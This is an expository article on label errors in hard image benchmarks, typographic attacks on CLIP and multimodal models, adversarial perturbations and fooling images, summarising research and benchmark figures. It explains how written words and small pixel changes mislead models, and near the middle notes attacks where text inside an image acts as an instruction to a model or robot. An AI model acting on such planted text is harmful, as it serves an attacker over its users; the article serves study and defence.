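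Stricter screens leave a larger share of mislabelled photographs in the pool. Keeping only the photographs that one widely used classifier, ResNet-50, got wrong left about a quarter of them, and 28% of those were mislabelled. Each time Guo halved the number remaining by requiring more classifiers to fail, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.34. A second classifier often recognises a difficult object that the first one missed, which removes the photograph from the pool. But if the label is wrong, a second classifier that recognises the object correctly also contradicts the label, so the photograph stays.

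Only some of the other 39% are the hard photographs a test builder wants. Photographs with a correct label but several labelled objects, like the desk, make up 26% of the survivors. Just 11% of the survivors are correctly labelled photographs of a single object for which no classifier named anything present. For 71% of the survivors, at least one of the 66 classifiers named something the annotators had also found in the picture.

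Guo also ranked the photographs by the probability the classifiers gave to the official label, a standard way to search for labelling mistakes. Selecting the same number of photographs, starting with the lowest probability, gave a set in which 58% had wrong labels and 77% had also been kept by the strictest screen. The screen for making the test harder had therefore selected much the same photographs as a search for labelling errors.

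The 61% may be somewhat too high. The screen picks out the photographs where models reject the original label, so if models' suggestions swayed the annotators, they probably did so most often on these photographs. ReImageNet and ReaL also disagree on 14% of the photographs about whether the original label is right.

An earlier study, *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021), compared eleven very different classifiers and found that 11.5% of ImageNet's test photographs were misclassified by nearly all of them. It concluded that label errors had only a minor influence on this group. But it relied on software that had flagged about 6% of the labels as wrong, roughly half the share that Volkov and colleagues later found by hand. Its screen for hard photographs was also less strict than Guo's. For a screen that lets through 11.5% of photographs, Guo's fitted curve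 predicts that about 40% of those photographs have wrong labels.

### Does it happen outside ImageNet?

The effect was even stronger in two other sets of pictures. Of the ImageNetV2 photographs that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 67% were mislabelled, compared with the 46% Guo's curve predicted. In CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, people disagree with only 0.8% of the labels. Yet about half of the pictures left after the strictest screens were mislabelled, though that could be as few as 7 out of 13. The best of these classifiers made very few mistakes on correctly labelled pictures, so few of those pictures were left after screening.

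Guo found a similar pattern in VQA v2, a set of questions about photographs, each answered by ten people. Fewer than half of the ten gave the official answer for 19% of all questions, and for 66% of the questions that six models all failed. One question that all six failed asks why an animal's stripe is "this way". Only one person gave the official answer, "photoshop", while others said "heredity", "painted" and "birth defect".

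*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) removed items from text benchmarks if simple classifiers could answer them using a language model's internal representations. Human annotators had disagreed on a disproportionate share of the remaining items, and the ranking of models changed depending on which model was used as the filter. Phang and colleagues point out that disagreement doesn't prove a label wrong, since a sentence can have two reasonable readings. But an item with two reasonable readings is still badly posed if only one answer is scored as correct.

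### Three published hard sets

*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) consists of artificial pictures. The team asked an image generator for combinations such as a backpack in a wheat field and labeled each picture with the requested object. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, got about 94% of these right. The team then kept only the pictures that four models all got wrong and checked them by hand. One showed a plunger on a badminton court, which CLIP labeled "tennis racket".

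When Guo applied the same four-model rule to ImageNet's photographs, the rule kept 10.8% of them. Of these, 41.4% were mislabelled, close to the 41.5% the curve had predicted. This shows what the rule selects from a pool like ImageNet, but the published pictures came from a different source, and students and 679 paid workers checked them, so their error rate could be much lower.

*ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) used a stricter screen. The researchers took pictures from ImageNet and related test sets and kept those that CLIP misclassified in all 324 differently zoomed and cropped versions. They knew that many labels were doubtful, and removed 295 obviously hopeless pictures, including a completely black one labelled "great white shark". One author flagged another 3,133 for students to review, and 2,280 of these were removed too. After dropping 370 more from overlapping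 categories such as "tub" and "bathtub", the researchers had 10,980 pictures left, and estimated that 14.7% of them still had labelling errors.

Guo's estimate is more than twice as high. About half the pictures come from ImageNet's test photographs, so Guo could match them to the new labels. Of the 5,464 with a clear annotation, 32% had no correct label among the answers ImageNet-Hard accepts. For the other half, mostly sketches and photographs of household objects, a volunteer checked a sample and found wrong labels on 41% of the 143 pictures they could judge.

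ImageNet-A did much better. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected pictures from websites such as iNaturalist and Flickr and deleted any that a ResNet-50 classified correctly in any of ten crops. Graduate students memorised the categories and spent several months choosing clear pictures of a single object. Of the 81,413 dragonfly pictures collected, 8,925 remained after filtering by the classifiers. Software cut these to 1,452 so that no one kind of misclassification dominated, and the students chose 80.

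The same volunteer judged 200 pictures from ImageNet-A without seeing any model's answers. Of the 140 they could decide, 10% had a wrong label, about the same as in ImageNet itself. This estimate is very uncertain because the other 60 were unclear. Across all 200 pictures, the rate would be 7% if those 60 labels were all right and 37% if they were all wrong. The volunteer had also missed 4 of 14 known wrong labels in a check.

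Part of the explanation may be that ImageNet-A uses only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Guo repeated the classifier step on ImageNet's own photographs from these categories. Only 2.3% survived, and 24% of those were mislabelled, far below the predicted 60%. When the classifier could choose from all 1,000 categories, 6.9% survived and 28% of those were mislabelled. Shortening the list rules out many confusions for correctly and wrongly labelled photographs alike, so fewer photographs survive but the share that are mislabelled stays nearly the same.

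The short list can't be the whole explanation, because 24% is still almost four times the 6.5% error rate for those 200 categories before screening. The students' selection probably removed many of the remaining errors, although the labels on the source websites may also have been better to begin with.

AdVQA, a set of questions about pictures, also suggests that careful checking works. It includes only questions that had fooled a model and for which at least two people judged that the picture contained the answer. Guo expected AdVQA to have more disputed answers than VQA v2 but found fewer, 10.5% against 19.2%.

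### Estimates for other derived test sets

Volkov and colleagues estimated how many pictures are mislabelled in six test sets that use ImageNet's categories, without relabelling them. They took the pictures on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 gave the same answer, and used the new ImageNet labels to measure how often such a shared answer is wrong. If shared answers disagreed with another test set's labels more often than that error rate, they attributed the excess to bad labels.

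The two models gave the same answer for 3,541 ImageNet-A pictures, and that answer differed from the label for 14.80% of them. On ImageNet, the rate was 2.57%. The difference of 12.23 percentage points amounts to 433 of the 3,541 pictures.

| Test set | Pictures | Estimated minimum mislabelled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 433 | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 50,889 | 2,861 | 5.6% |
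| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 436 | 4.4% |
| ObjectNet (household objects) | 18,574 | 436 | 2.3% |
| CounterAnimal (animals) | 13,334 | 293 | 2.2% |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 30,000 | 456 | 1.5% |

Volkov and colleagues call these lower bounds because the method misses any mislabelled picture on which the two models disagree or both repeat the wrong label. But they also assume the models behave the same way on ImageNet and the other sets. That is doubtful for ImageNet-A, whose pictures were chosen because they mislead classifiers. The two models may well share more mistakes on it, so some of the 433 labels could be correct.

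### What correcting the labels changes

A third of the ImageNet pictures in ImageNet-Hard are mislabelled, but Guo's results show that how much correcting them raises scores depends on the rescoring method. Lenient rescoring accepts both the old label and the correct ones, which raises the best model's score from 62.5% to 70.5%. Strict rescoring accepts only what the annotators found in the picture and leaves out pictures with nothing from any ImageNet category. On the remaining 4,767 pictures, the same model's score rises from 64.3% to 65.3%, a gain that could be due to chance.

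The score changes little because the reversed verdicts nearly cancel out. Strict rescoring overturns 26% of the model's recorded failures, which adds about 9 points, and 13% of its recorded successes, which subtracts about 8. The model had been getting credit for naming objects that weren't there. On the 697 pictures in which the annotators found nothing from any category, it matched the old label 50.8% of the time. Either it had learned ImageNet's labelling habits or the annotators had missed some objects, or probably both.

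The ranking of models barely changes either. Under strict rescoring, none of the top ten moves more than two places. Comparisons between types of model are less reliable. Guo checked whether models like CLIP do better on ImageNet-Hard than their ordinary ImageNet scores predict. They did 3.7 points worse than predicted with the original labels, and 2.1 points better with corrected labels for the whole set. But many of those corrections came from AI judges, and on the half that people relabelled, the models still did worse than predicted.

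The hardest photographs are still hard after the bad labels are removed. Guo took the 5,735 ImageNet photographs that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and tested 36 other models on them. The 36 models averaged 22% accuracy, and nearly half of their errors were on mislabelled photographs. Both relabelling projects agreed that 444 of the photographs showed a single, correctly labelled object. The models averaged 44% on those 444, compared with 79% on all of ImageNet's test photographs.

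## Does a model fooled by a written word misperceive the object?

The evidence so far suggests that a model fooled by a written word usually doesn't misperceive the object. A model that calls an apple an iPod because someone has stuck that word on it generally still carries information about the apple, and researchers can often recover it. "iPod" is still a wrong answer, because the picture shows an apple with a paper label, not an iPod. For the desk photograph, by contrast, "keyboard" was a true answer that the answer key left out.

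In a typographic attack, someone places a written word in an image so that a model answers with the word instead of the object. These attacks became known through CLIP, a model OpenAI released in January 2021 that many later systems use to process images.

### How CLIP chooses an answer

CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for pictures and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers. OpenAI trained the networks together on pictures and captions from the internet, so that a picture's vector lies close to the vector of its own caption and far from those of other captions.

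To classify a photograph with CLIP, the user writes a caption for each possible answer, such as "a photo of an apple" and "a photo of an iPod". CLIP turns the picture and each caption into vectors, then picks the caption that best matches the picture (Fort, *Pixels still beat text*, 2021). This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no extra training on the categories.

The usual measure of the match between a picture vector v and a caption vector t_j is the cosine of the angle between them:

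c_j = (v · t_j) / (|v| |t_j|)

A function called softmax then turns these similarities into shares that add up to 100%:

p_j = exp(s × c_j) / Σ exp(s × c_k), summed over every caption k on the list

The scale factor s is fixed after training. Each share measures how well a caption fits relative to the others on the list, so a caption with a 99% share fits much better than the others but may still fit badly.

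### The apple with a paper label

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied the neurons in CLIP's image network. Some respond to the same subject in any form. One, for example, responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". The team put wrong handwritten labels on several common objects to test whether handwriting alone could change CLIP's answer.

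CLIP correctly classified a Granny Smith apple, but when the apple had a piece of paper reading "iPod" on it, CLIP classified it as an iPod "with near certainty", according to the Alignment Newsletter. Goh and colleagues also printed words across existing photographs, repeating the word eight times on each one. A meerkat with "iPod" printed over it scored 95.5% for iPod and 0.2% for meerkat. A Chihuahua originally scored 17.5% for Chihuahua, higher than for any other category. Adding the word "pizza" lowered that score to 1.5%, and pizza scored 83.7%.

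The press took this as a failure of vision. Vice's *Ultra sophisticated computer vision defeated by pen and paper* said that CLIP could never look past the label to see the apple. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary for general readers, called such answers absurd.

The lower-ranked answers suggest that the model still detected the animal. For the meerkat, the five answers after "iPod" were weasel, remote control, hamster, meerkat and mongoose. Four of these are small furry mammals, though most of the 1,000 available categories are not. For the Chihuahua with "pizza" on it, four of the top nine answers were dog breeds. If the word had kept the model from detecting the animal, there would be no reason for these categories to rank so high.

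People make a similar mistake. In the Stroop test, they name the ink colour of a printed colour word. They are slower and make more mistakes when the word "green" is printed in red, although they can see the red clearly. Goh and colleagues gave CLIP the same task and found a very high error rate. They point out that CLIP, unlike a person, can't slow down when the task gets harder.

### Was it the wrong question?

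Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, cautioned in 2021 against saying that "CLIP thinks it is looking at an iPod". He wrote that CLIP had to complete a caption with a single ImageNet category, so it might "know" that the picture showed an apple with a paper label and still pick "iPod".

A Twitter post of 7 March 2021, three days after the article came out, explained why CLIP might do this. Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Apples are green" uses the word to talk about fruit, while "'apple' has five letters" mentions the word itself. Someone captioning a photograph of an apple that has a large "iPod" label on it may well write "iPod" to mention the word on the label. CLIP learned from captions, so it is sensible for it to match the photograph with "iPod" even though there is no iPod in the picture.

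The post also proposed a fix, which was to offer CLIP captions that describe the writing explicitly. An example with invented similarities and a scale factor of 100 shows how this can work:

| Caption | Similarity | Share with the first two captions | Share with all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of an apple | 0.24 | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| a photo of an iPod | 0.30 | 99.75% | 4.74% |
| an apple with a label reading "iPod" | 0.33 | – | 95.25% |

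The picture's vector is the same in both columns, and "iPod" still beats "apple" by about 400 to one. The top caption changes only because the list now includes one that matches the picture better. If the new caption had a similarity of 0.29, "iPod" would keep 73% of the probability and still rank first.

The post reported that the real fix worked on a small set of pictures but failed on some of the examples in OpenAI's article, and it raised the possibility that the captions merely suited the pictures already tried. Shah nevertheless drafted a summary for his readers saying the result demonstrated that CLIP does "know" it is looking at an apple with paper on it.

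That conclusion is too strong even where the fix works. The winning caption contains the word "iPod", so it might win because of the label alone. A better test would keep the label the same and change the object, with captions such as "an apple with a label reading iPod" and "a mug with a label reading iPod". CLIP could then pass only by using information about the apple.

The use–mention argument also explains CLIP's mistake better than it excuses it, because the short list contains one correct answer. "A photo of an apple" is true of the picture and "a photo of an iPod" is false, so a reader who took the captions literally would easily choose the right one.

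Moreover, the attack works without any captions. Goh and colleagues tested it on a probe trained on top of CLIP's picture network to give ImageNet's categories. They added words to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how often the answer switched to the category they were aiming for:

| Added text | Target category | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
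| shark | great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The probe learned from labels that name objects, so confusion about what a caption means can't explain these results. But it may have learned to rely on writing, since words in ordinary photographs rarely contradict the objects they appear on.

### Can the object and the word be recovered separately?

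If CLIP represented an apple marked "iPod" exactly as it represents an iPod, no method could recover the apple from the vector. CLIP's representations of writing and objects do overlap. The neuron that responds to piggy banks also responds to dollar signs, which is how Goh and colleagues found the dollar-sign attack. *QuISE* (2026), a paper on defences, reports that Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau also linked the mistakes to an entanglement of written and visual concepts in the image encoder, in *Disentangling Visual and Written Concepts in CLIP* (2022).

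Text and visual content are only partly entangled in CLIP's representation. A 2024 method separates them using mirror images. A mirrored apple still looks like an apple, but mirrored writing is hard to read. Researchers found that flipping a picture changed the part of the representation that reflects text but left the visual part much the same, so they could split the two by comparing the original and flipped versions. From the textual part, they could identify the added word 73.95% of the time, up from 39.32% without the split. Accuracy at naming the object in pictures with misleading words rose by 4.17% on real photographs and by 5.89% on artificial ones.

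*Dyslexify*, by Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, found specialised attention heads in the second half of CLIP's layers. Attention heads move information from one part of the picture's representation to another, and these pick up written words and pass them to the vector that summarises the whole picture. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) also located components that mainly encode words. Simple interventions on those components, with no further training, made CLIP substantially better at naming objects despite misleading words.

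This is good evidence that the network had registered the object, because the interventions added no information about apples. Fort saw something similar when he changed the image instead of the network. When he altered the pixels of a misleading sticker on a picture of a bird, "bird" began to regain some of its share, apparently because the sticker had become harder to read.

The same evidence also counts against blaming the question alone. The researchers kept the categories the same and improved the answers by changing the model. This looks like the middle row of the toy classifier example in the first section, where the right information was present but the model still erred because something else outweighed it.

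The comparison is inexact because the toy's fault was in its final step, while CLIP mixes the word into its summary of the picture before it compares any captions. Anyone who uses only that summary therefore gets the word mixed in with the rest of the picture.

### What happens when the question is clearer?

Many newer models can answer questions in words, so researchers can ask them directly what a picture shows. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,162 photographs of objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock next to "taxi". The photographs cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words. For comparison, the dataset includes a second version of each photograph with the writing painted over in the colour of the note.

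They asked multimodal language models "What entity is depicted in the image?" and offered two options, the object and the word. The caption argument hardly applies to this wording, because the photograph depicts a clock and a sticky note, not a taxi. CLIP and 98 similar models can't answer questions, so they matched the picture to captions for the same two options.

| Model | Accuracy, word covered | Accuracy, word visible | Drop in points |
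|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (OpenAI, ViT-L-14-336) | 99.22% | 33.85% | 65.4 |
| LLaVA-Llama3 8B | 98.09% | 39.50% | 58.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.14% | 52.02% | 47.1 |
| LLaVA 1.6 13B | 98.88% | 58.00% | 40.9 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.88% | 71.01% | 27.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.42% | 81.67% | 15.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.40% | 84.68% | 14.7 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 98.97% | 84.85% | 14.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.23% | 88.12% | 11.1 |
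| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31% | 91.13% | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o | 99.48% | 96.82% | 2.7 |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the first two models did worse than chance when the word was visible. The CLIP-style models lost 26 points on average. With the writing covered, all the models in the table recognised almost every object, so the objects themselves weren't difficult.

The LLaVA models all use the picture network of the CLIP model in the first row. Matching that network's output directly against captions gave the right answer for only 34% of the attacked photographs, while attaching the network to a large language model gave the right answer for 85%. Much of the information about the object must therefore survive in the network's output, and the larger language model makes better use of it. The comparison is imperfect because LLaVA passes the language model more than CLIP's single summary vector,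 and its training may also have adjusted the picture network.

A more resistant image encoder didn't help by itself. Westerhoff and colleagues built a small LLaVA model around a version of CLIP that loses only 25 points on these photographs. The model's accuracy with the word visible was 45.5%, compared with 54.7% for the original LLaVA, and it was also less accurate with the word covered. They tried only one small language model and made no fine adjustments, so the result is preliminary.

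In an appendix, *SCAM* adds the warning "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question. The team expected an improvement, based on earlier work, but the models remained about as easy to mislead. Clarification should have helped if the models had simply misunderstood what was wanted, but this warning is a weak test of that because it uses a technical term and doesn't tell the model to name the physical object and ignore the writing.

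Differences between models given the same task are harder to explain by its wording. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ten versions of one CLIP-style network, trained in the same way on different collections of pictures and captions. With the word visible, their accuracy ranged from 68.4% to 91.8%. Larger sticky notes also caused more mistakes.

A model may also resist the attack only because it can't read. That is probably why one small CLIP-style model, trained on relatively little data, scored 89.2% with the word covered and 90.8% with it visible. A model of the same design trained on a much larger collection fell from 98.5% to 74.7% when the word was visible. Similarly, *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that typographic attacks reduced CLIP models' accuracy far more than that of standard image classifiers, which don't learn from captions.

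A model that reads well can also be good at resisting misleading words. Larger LLaVA models do better on reading tests and make fewer mistakes on images with misleading sticky notes, but Westerhoff and colleagues cite another study that found the opposite relationship.

The newest model in the table with a dated version, Claude Sonnet 4, is from May 2025, so the figures can't show how often the leading models of late 2026 make this mistake. GPT-4o's small drop suggests that it may be rare among them, but it had not disappeared by July 2026. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* applied its interventions to the picture networks of several recent multimodal models and substantially improved their answers to questions about pictures with misleading text.

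### When the word is the best evidence

A model that ignored all writing would pass every test in this section, but it would be worse at recognising many things. For example, the label on a sealed tin is usually the only visible sign of what is inside. Volkov and colleagues flagged ImageNet photographs that can be identified only from visible text, and 284 of these have a single correct label.

GPT-5.4 scored 87.3% on these photographs, 9.5 points above its average for all photographs with a single correct label. Qwen3-VL gained 15.6 points and the largest SigLIP 2 gained 6.4. EfficientNetV2, a conventional classifier, scored 6.7 points below its own average on them, so the photographs weren't simply easier. Models that learn from both pictures and language appear to have an advantage when an object's name or brand is in view.

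Reliance on text can therefore produce correct answers as well as mistakes, and a correct answer may be weak evidence that a model recognised the object. Fort added a sticker with the right category name to all 10,000 test pictures in CIFAR-10, the set of tiny pictures from the previous section. CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%, which means it correctly classified all 1,263 pictures it had got wrong without the sticker.

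The sticky-note photographs are a fair test because the object is always in plain view and the word adds nothing. A model should rely on writing when the object is hidden or unclear, and give it little weight when the object is visible and contradicts it. A test with only misleading words or only helpful words cannot show whether a model does this.

### Why a deployed system is at risk either way

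Suppose a shop's self-checkout uses CLIP to identify goods, and a customer puts a label reading "onion" on an expensive melon. If the checkout charges for an onion, the shop loses money whether CLIP failed to detect the melon or detected it but gave a higher score to the caption that matched the label. OpenAI made a similar point in 2021, calling such attacks "far from simply an academic concern". The attacks work on photographs of handwritten text and need only pen and paper.

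The cause matters more for choosing a repair. If the captions cause the error, the developer can change them and keep the model. Defense-Prefix, a method that Azuma and Matsui published in 2023, does this automatically by putting a specially trained token before each category name in the captions. If the model gives writing too much weight, the developer may need to alter or replace the model, as the work on attention heads suggests.

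Rewriting captions by hand gives limited protection because the shop has to choose its captions in advance, and the customer can then try any word. A general caption such as "an object with a misleading label" might catch some attempts, but it wouldn't identify the item to charge for.

Better object recognition won't make systems that act on what they read safe. A robot could identify every object correctly and still follow instructions on a sign that an attacker had put there. *QuISE* describes attacks in which a model treats text inside an image as an instruction, and *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) cites an experiment in which text in a scene influenced a robot's actions.

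## Do adversarial images show that a model represents the world wrongly?

Some do. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to alter a model's output. If the original photograph is clear and the change is too slight to confuse a person, the question still has one right answer, and a model that gives a different one is wrong. Other adversarial images show no recognisable object, mix the features of two objects, or differ so much from the original that its label no longer fits. Failures on those images are weaker evidence about what a model represents.

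### Small changes to a clear photograph

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers from 0 to 255 for the intensity of red, green and blue. An attacker starts with a photograph that a network classifies correctly and calculates how a slight change in each number would affect the output. The attacker then adjusts each number slightly in the direction that makes a chosen wrong answer more probable, and repeats this until the network gives that answer.

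A norm bound keeps the result close to the original. A norm is a measure of the size of a change, and attackers mostly use one of two. If δ_i is the change to the i-th number and ε is the limit, the bounds are:

L∞ bound: the largest |δ_i| ≤ ε

L2 bound: √(Σ δ_i²) ≤ ε

The L∞ bound limits how much each number can change. With ε = 8, a red intensity of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Researchers usually rescale the intensities to run from 0 to 1 and write this limit as 8/255. The L2 bound limits the combined size of all the changes, so a big change in one corner leaves less room for changes in the rest of the picture.

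Attacks can defeat an ordinary network even under very small limits. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, attacked a ResNet-50 trained in the usual way on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. Its accuracy was 3.7% under a limit of 3/255 and 0.7% under 8/255. Adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and teach it the right answers to the altered pictures, raised accuracy at 8/255 to 61.6%, but the network trained this way still scored only 14.2% at 16/255.

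Adversarial images are the strongest case for a real failure, because the excuses from earlier sections don't apply. Unlike the desk photograph, an adversarial image has one obvious answer. It contains no misleading word, its label is correct, and the network usually gave that label before the attacker changed the image.

CLIP fails in the same way. In January 2021, Fort tested whether such an attack exploits a quirk of one caption or changes how CLIP encodes the picture (*Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*). He altered a photograph of an airplane until CLIP chose "frog". When he replaced the captions with near-synonyms, CLIP chose "toad". Another airplane photograph, altered to match "deer", also matched "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers", although the effect was much weaker with long descriptions like this.

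The captions for "frog" and "toad" probably have similar vectors, so a picture close to one would be close to the other anyway. But the result still shows that the perturbation had moved CLIP's summary of the whole picture towards frogs and toads in general. Rewording the captions would not have helped much. In his later experiments with stickers, Fort could still change the answer with a small perturbation even after putting the correct word on the picture.

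### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

The perturbation might have pushed the network in a meaningless direction, or it might have added something that real pictures of frogs have. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment designed to distinguish these possibilities.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment that began with a normally trained network. The researchers altered each training picture until the network gave a particular wrong answer, then made that answer the picture's new label. For CIFAR-10, they limited the change to an L2 norm of 0.5, which is about 2.3 on the 0–255 scale if spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 numbers. A dog with an almost invisible change, for example, was now labelled "frog", so the whole collection looked mislabelled to a person.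 The researchers then trained a new network on this collection alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

| Training labels | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, unaltered pictures | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Wrong labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Wrong labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

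Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most surprising, because the fixed rule gave every dog the same wrong label. A network that learned from the visible animals would have called dogs frogs and got nearly every test picture wrong. The actual network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for unaltered pictures.

Ilyas and colleagues explain this with two kinds of feature. A feature is any function f that takes a picture x and returns a number, such as how furry the picture looks. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the definitions are roughly:

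useful: average of y · f(x) > 0

robustly useful: average of [the lowest y · f(x + δ) that the bound allows] > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the label in ordinary pictures but not in attacked ones. Suppose that y · f(x) averages 0.2 and that an attacker who stays within the bound can lower it by 0.5 in every picture. Its average under attack is then −0.3, so the feature points to the wrong category. Normal training reinforces any feature that predicts the label, whether it is furriness or a faint pattern that no person would notice.

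On this account, the altered photograph contains visible evidence of a dog and faint evidence of a frog, and the network gives more weight to the faint evidence. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "human phenomenon" because people decided which changes count as small and which features ought to matter. The network learned a real regularity and did what its training rewarded.

The regularity explains the error, but the network's answer is still wrong, because the regularity concerns the photographs in a collection and someone who asks what a photograph shows wants to know about the animal. The experiment also shows a problem of construct validity, since a network can score well on normal test pictures by using patterns that have little to do with how people recognise animals.

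### Bugs as well as features

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published several replies. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations had carried faint traces of features that people do use. To test this, he trained a simple classifier, restricted to robust features, on the two mislabelled collections. With the random labels it reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10, so part of the 63.3% may come from such traces. (Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88% rather than 63.3%, but 88% matches the figure for the reduced ImageNet.) With the fixed rule it reached only 6.81%, below chance, which leaves the more surprising result intact.

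In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built perturbations that fool one network but contain nothing useful for another to learn. His method pushed the target network towards a wrong answer while keeping ten other networks' answers correct. The perturbations fooled the target 98.6% of the time but produced the same wrong answer in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard perturbations. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment, a new network trained on his perturbed pictures classified 2.5% of normal pictures correctly, compared with 23.7% for one trained with standard perturbations.

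In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that some adversarial examples are bugs, meaning accidents of one particular network. They had originally meant only that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because useful but fragile features would remain.

Crawford and colleagues later estimated how common each kind is. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and measured how far each successful perturbation moved the copies' average output. A shift of less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two categories suggests a bug. At a perturbation size of 3/255, 39.6% of the successful attacks fell below that threshold. At 8/255 only 0.2% did, so the larger perturbations almost always affected the copies too.

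The two kinds also react differently to small changes in the picture. Crawford and colleagues perturbed pictures by Nakkiran's method, then randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured them. The network returned to the right answer about 86% of the time, compared with 4.5% for standard perturbations. An error of Nakkiran's kind seems to depend on one exact arrangement of pixels, so it is poor evidence that the network's general representation of dogs is wrong. A standard perturbation is better evidence of that, because the error survives cropping and often appears in other networks.

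The argument about features is not settled. Ilyas and colleagues had also built a training set that kept mainly robust features, meaning those used by an adversarially trained network. Normal training on it produced some resistance to attack, which fit the expectation that robust features would be enough. But when Crawford and colleagues repeated this, accuracy under attack at 8/255 was 2.0%, against 61.6% for adversarial training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) had taken a similar gap as a sign that robust features alone don't make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues think instead that the fragile features come back because a network can build them from the same pictures.

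### Models that describe pictures

Multimodal language models have the same weakness. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment by Schlarmann and Hein in which changes of 1/255 were enough to control the captions that OpenFlamingo, an open model, wrote for pictures. Another team attacked Google's Bard without access to its internals and changed its description of the picture 22% of the time.

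Failure is harder to define when models describe pictures freely. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) tested four open models, the largest with about seven billion parameters, by asking for a one-sentence description of each altered picture. In a targeted attack, a judge checked whether the description fitted a second picture the attacker had chosen. A model that describes a harbour when shown a dog has clearly failed. In an untargeted attack, the judge checked only whether the new description differed in meaning from the old one. For the desk photograph, a model could switch from "a computer mouse beside a keyboard" to "a mobile phone on a desk", and the attack could count as a success even though both descriptions are true. Success rates for targeted attacks are therefore better evidence of misrepresentation.

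These results come from older or fairly small models, so they can't show how easily an attacker could mislead the leading models of late 2026.

### Pictures of nothing

Fooling images are adversarial images that a computer search generates without starting from a photograph. They look meaningless to people, but a network confidently assigns them to a category. A network that must choose one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories can't answer that the picture shows none of them. If it labels an orange-yellow blob "bagel", every other available label would have been wrong too.

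In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) gave people the same kind of forced choice. People saw 48 fooling images made for AlexNet, an influential early image classifier, and guessed which of two labels the machine had chosen for each. The other label came from a different image in the set. People picked the machine's label 74% of the time. In another version, people saw all 48 labels and simply answered the question "What is this?" According to Zhou and Firestone, 90% of people still agreed with the machine more often than chance.

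Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that this way of counting makes the agreement look stronger than it was. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person who matched the machine on two images counted as agreeing with it. By that standard, 45% of people clicking at random while blindfolded would agree too. None of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels matched the machine on even half of the images. Average agreement gives a clearer picture:

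| What people chose between | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's label and a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| The machine's first and second choices | 61.6% | 50% |
| All 48 labels, guessing the machine's answer | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| All 48 labels, asked "What is this?" | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Eight pictures resembling television static, for one label | 29.0% | 12.5% |

Agreement was above chance in every row, but a few images account for much of it. One labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chain-link fence. For 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance.

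The choice of alternative labels mattered even more. One fooling image contains a glowing orange curve, and the machine classified it as a volcano. Dujmović and colleagues asked people to choose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can all have a bright orange curve. Across ten images with alternatives like these, people chose the machine's label 28.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With random alternatives, they chose it 49.8% of the time for the same ten images, apparently because they used colour and rough shape to rule out the unlikely options.

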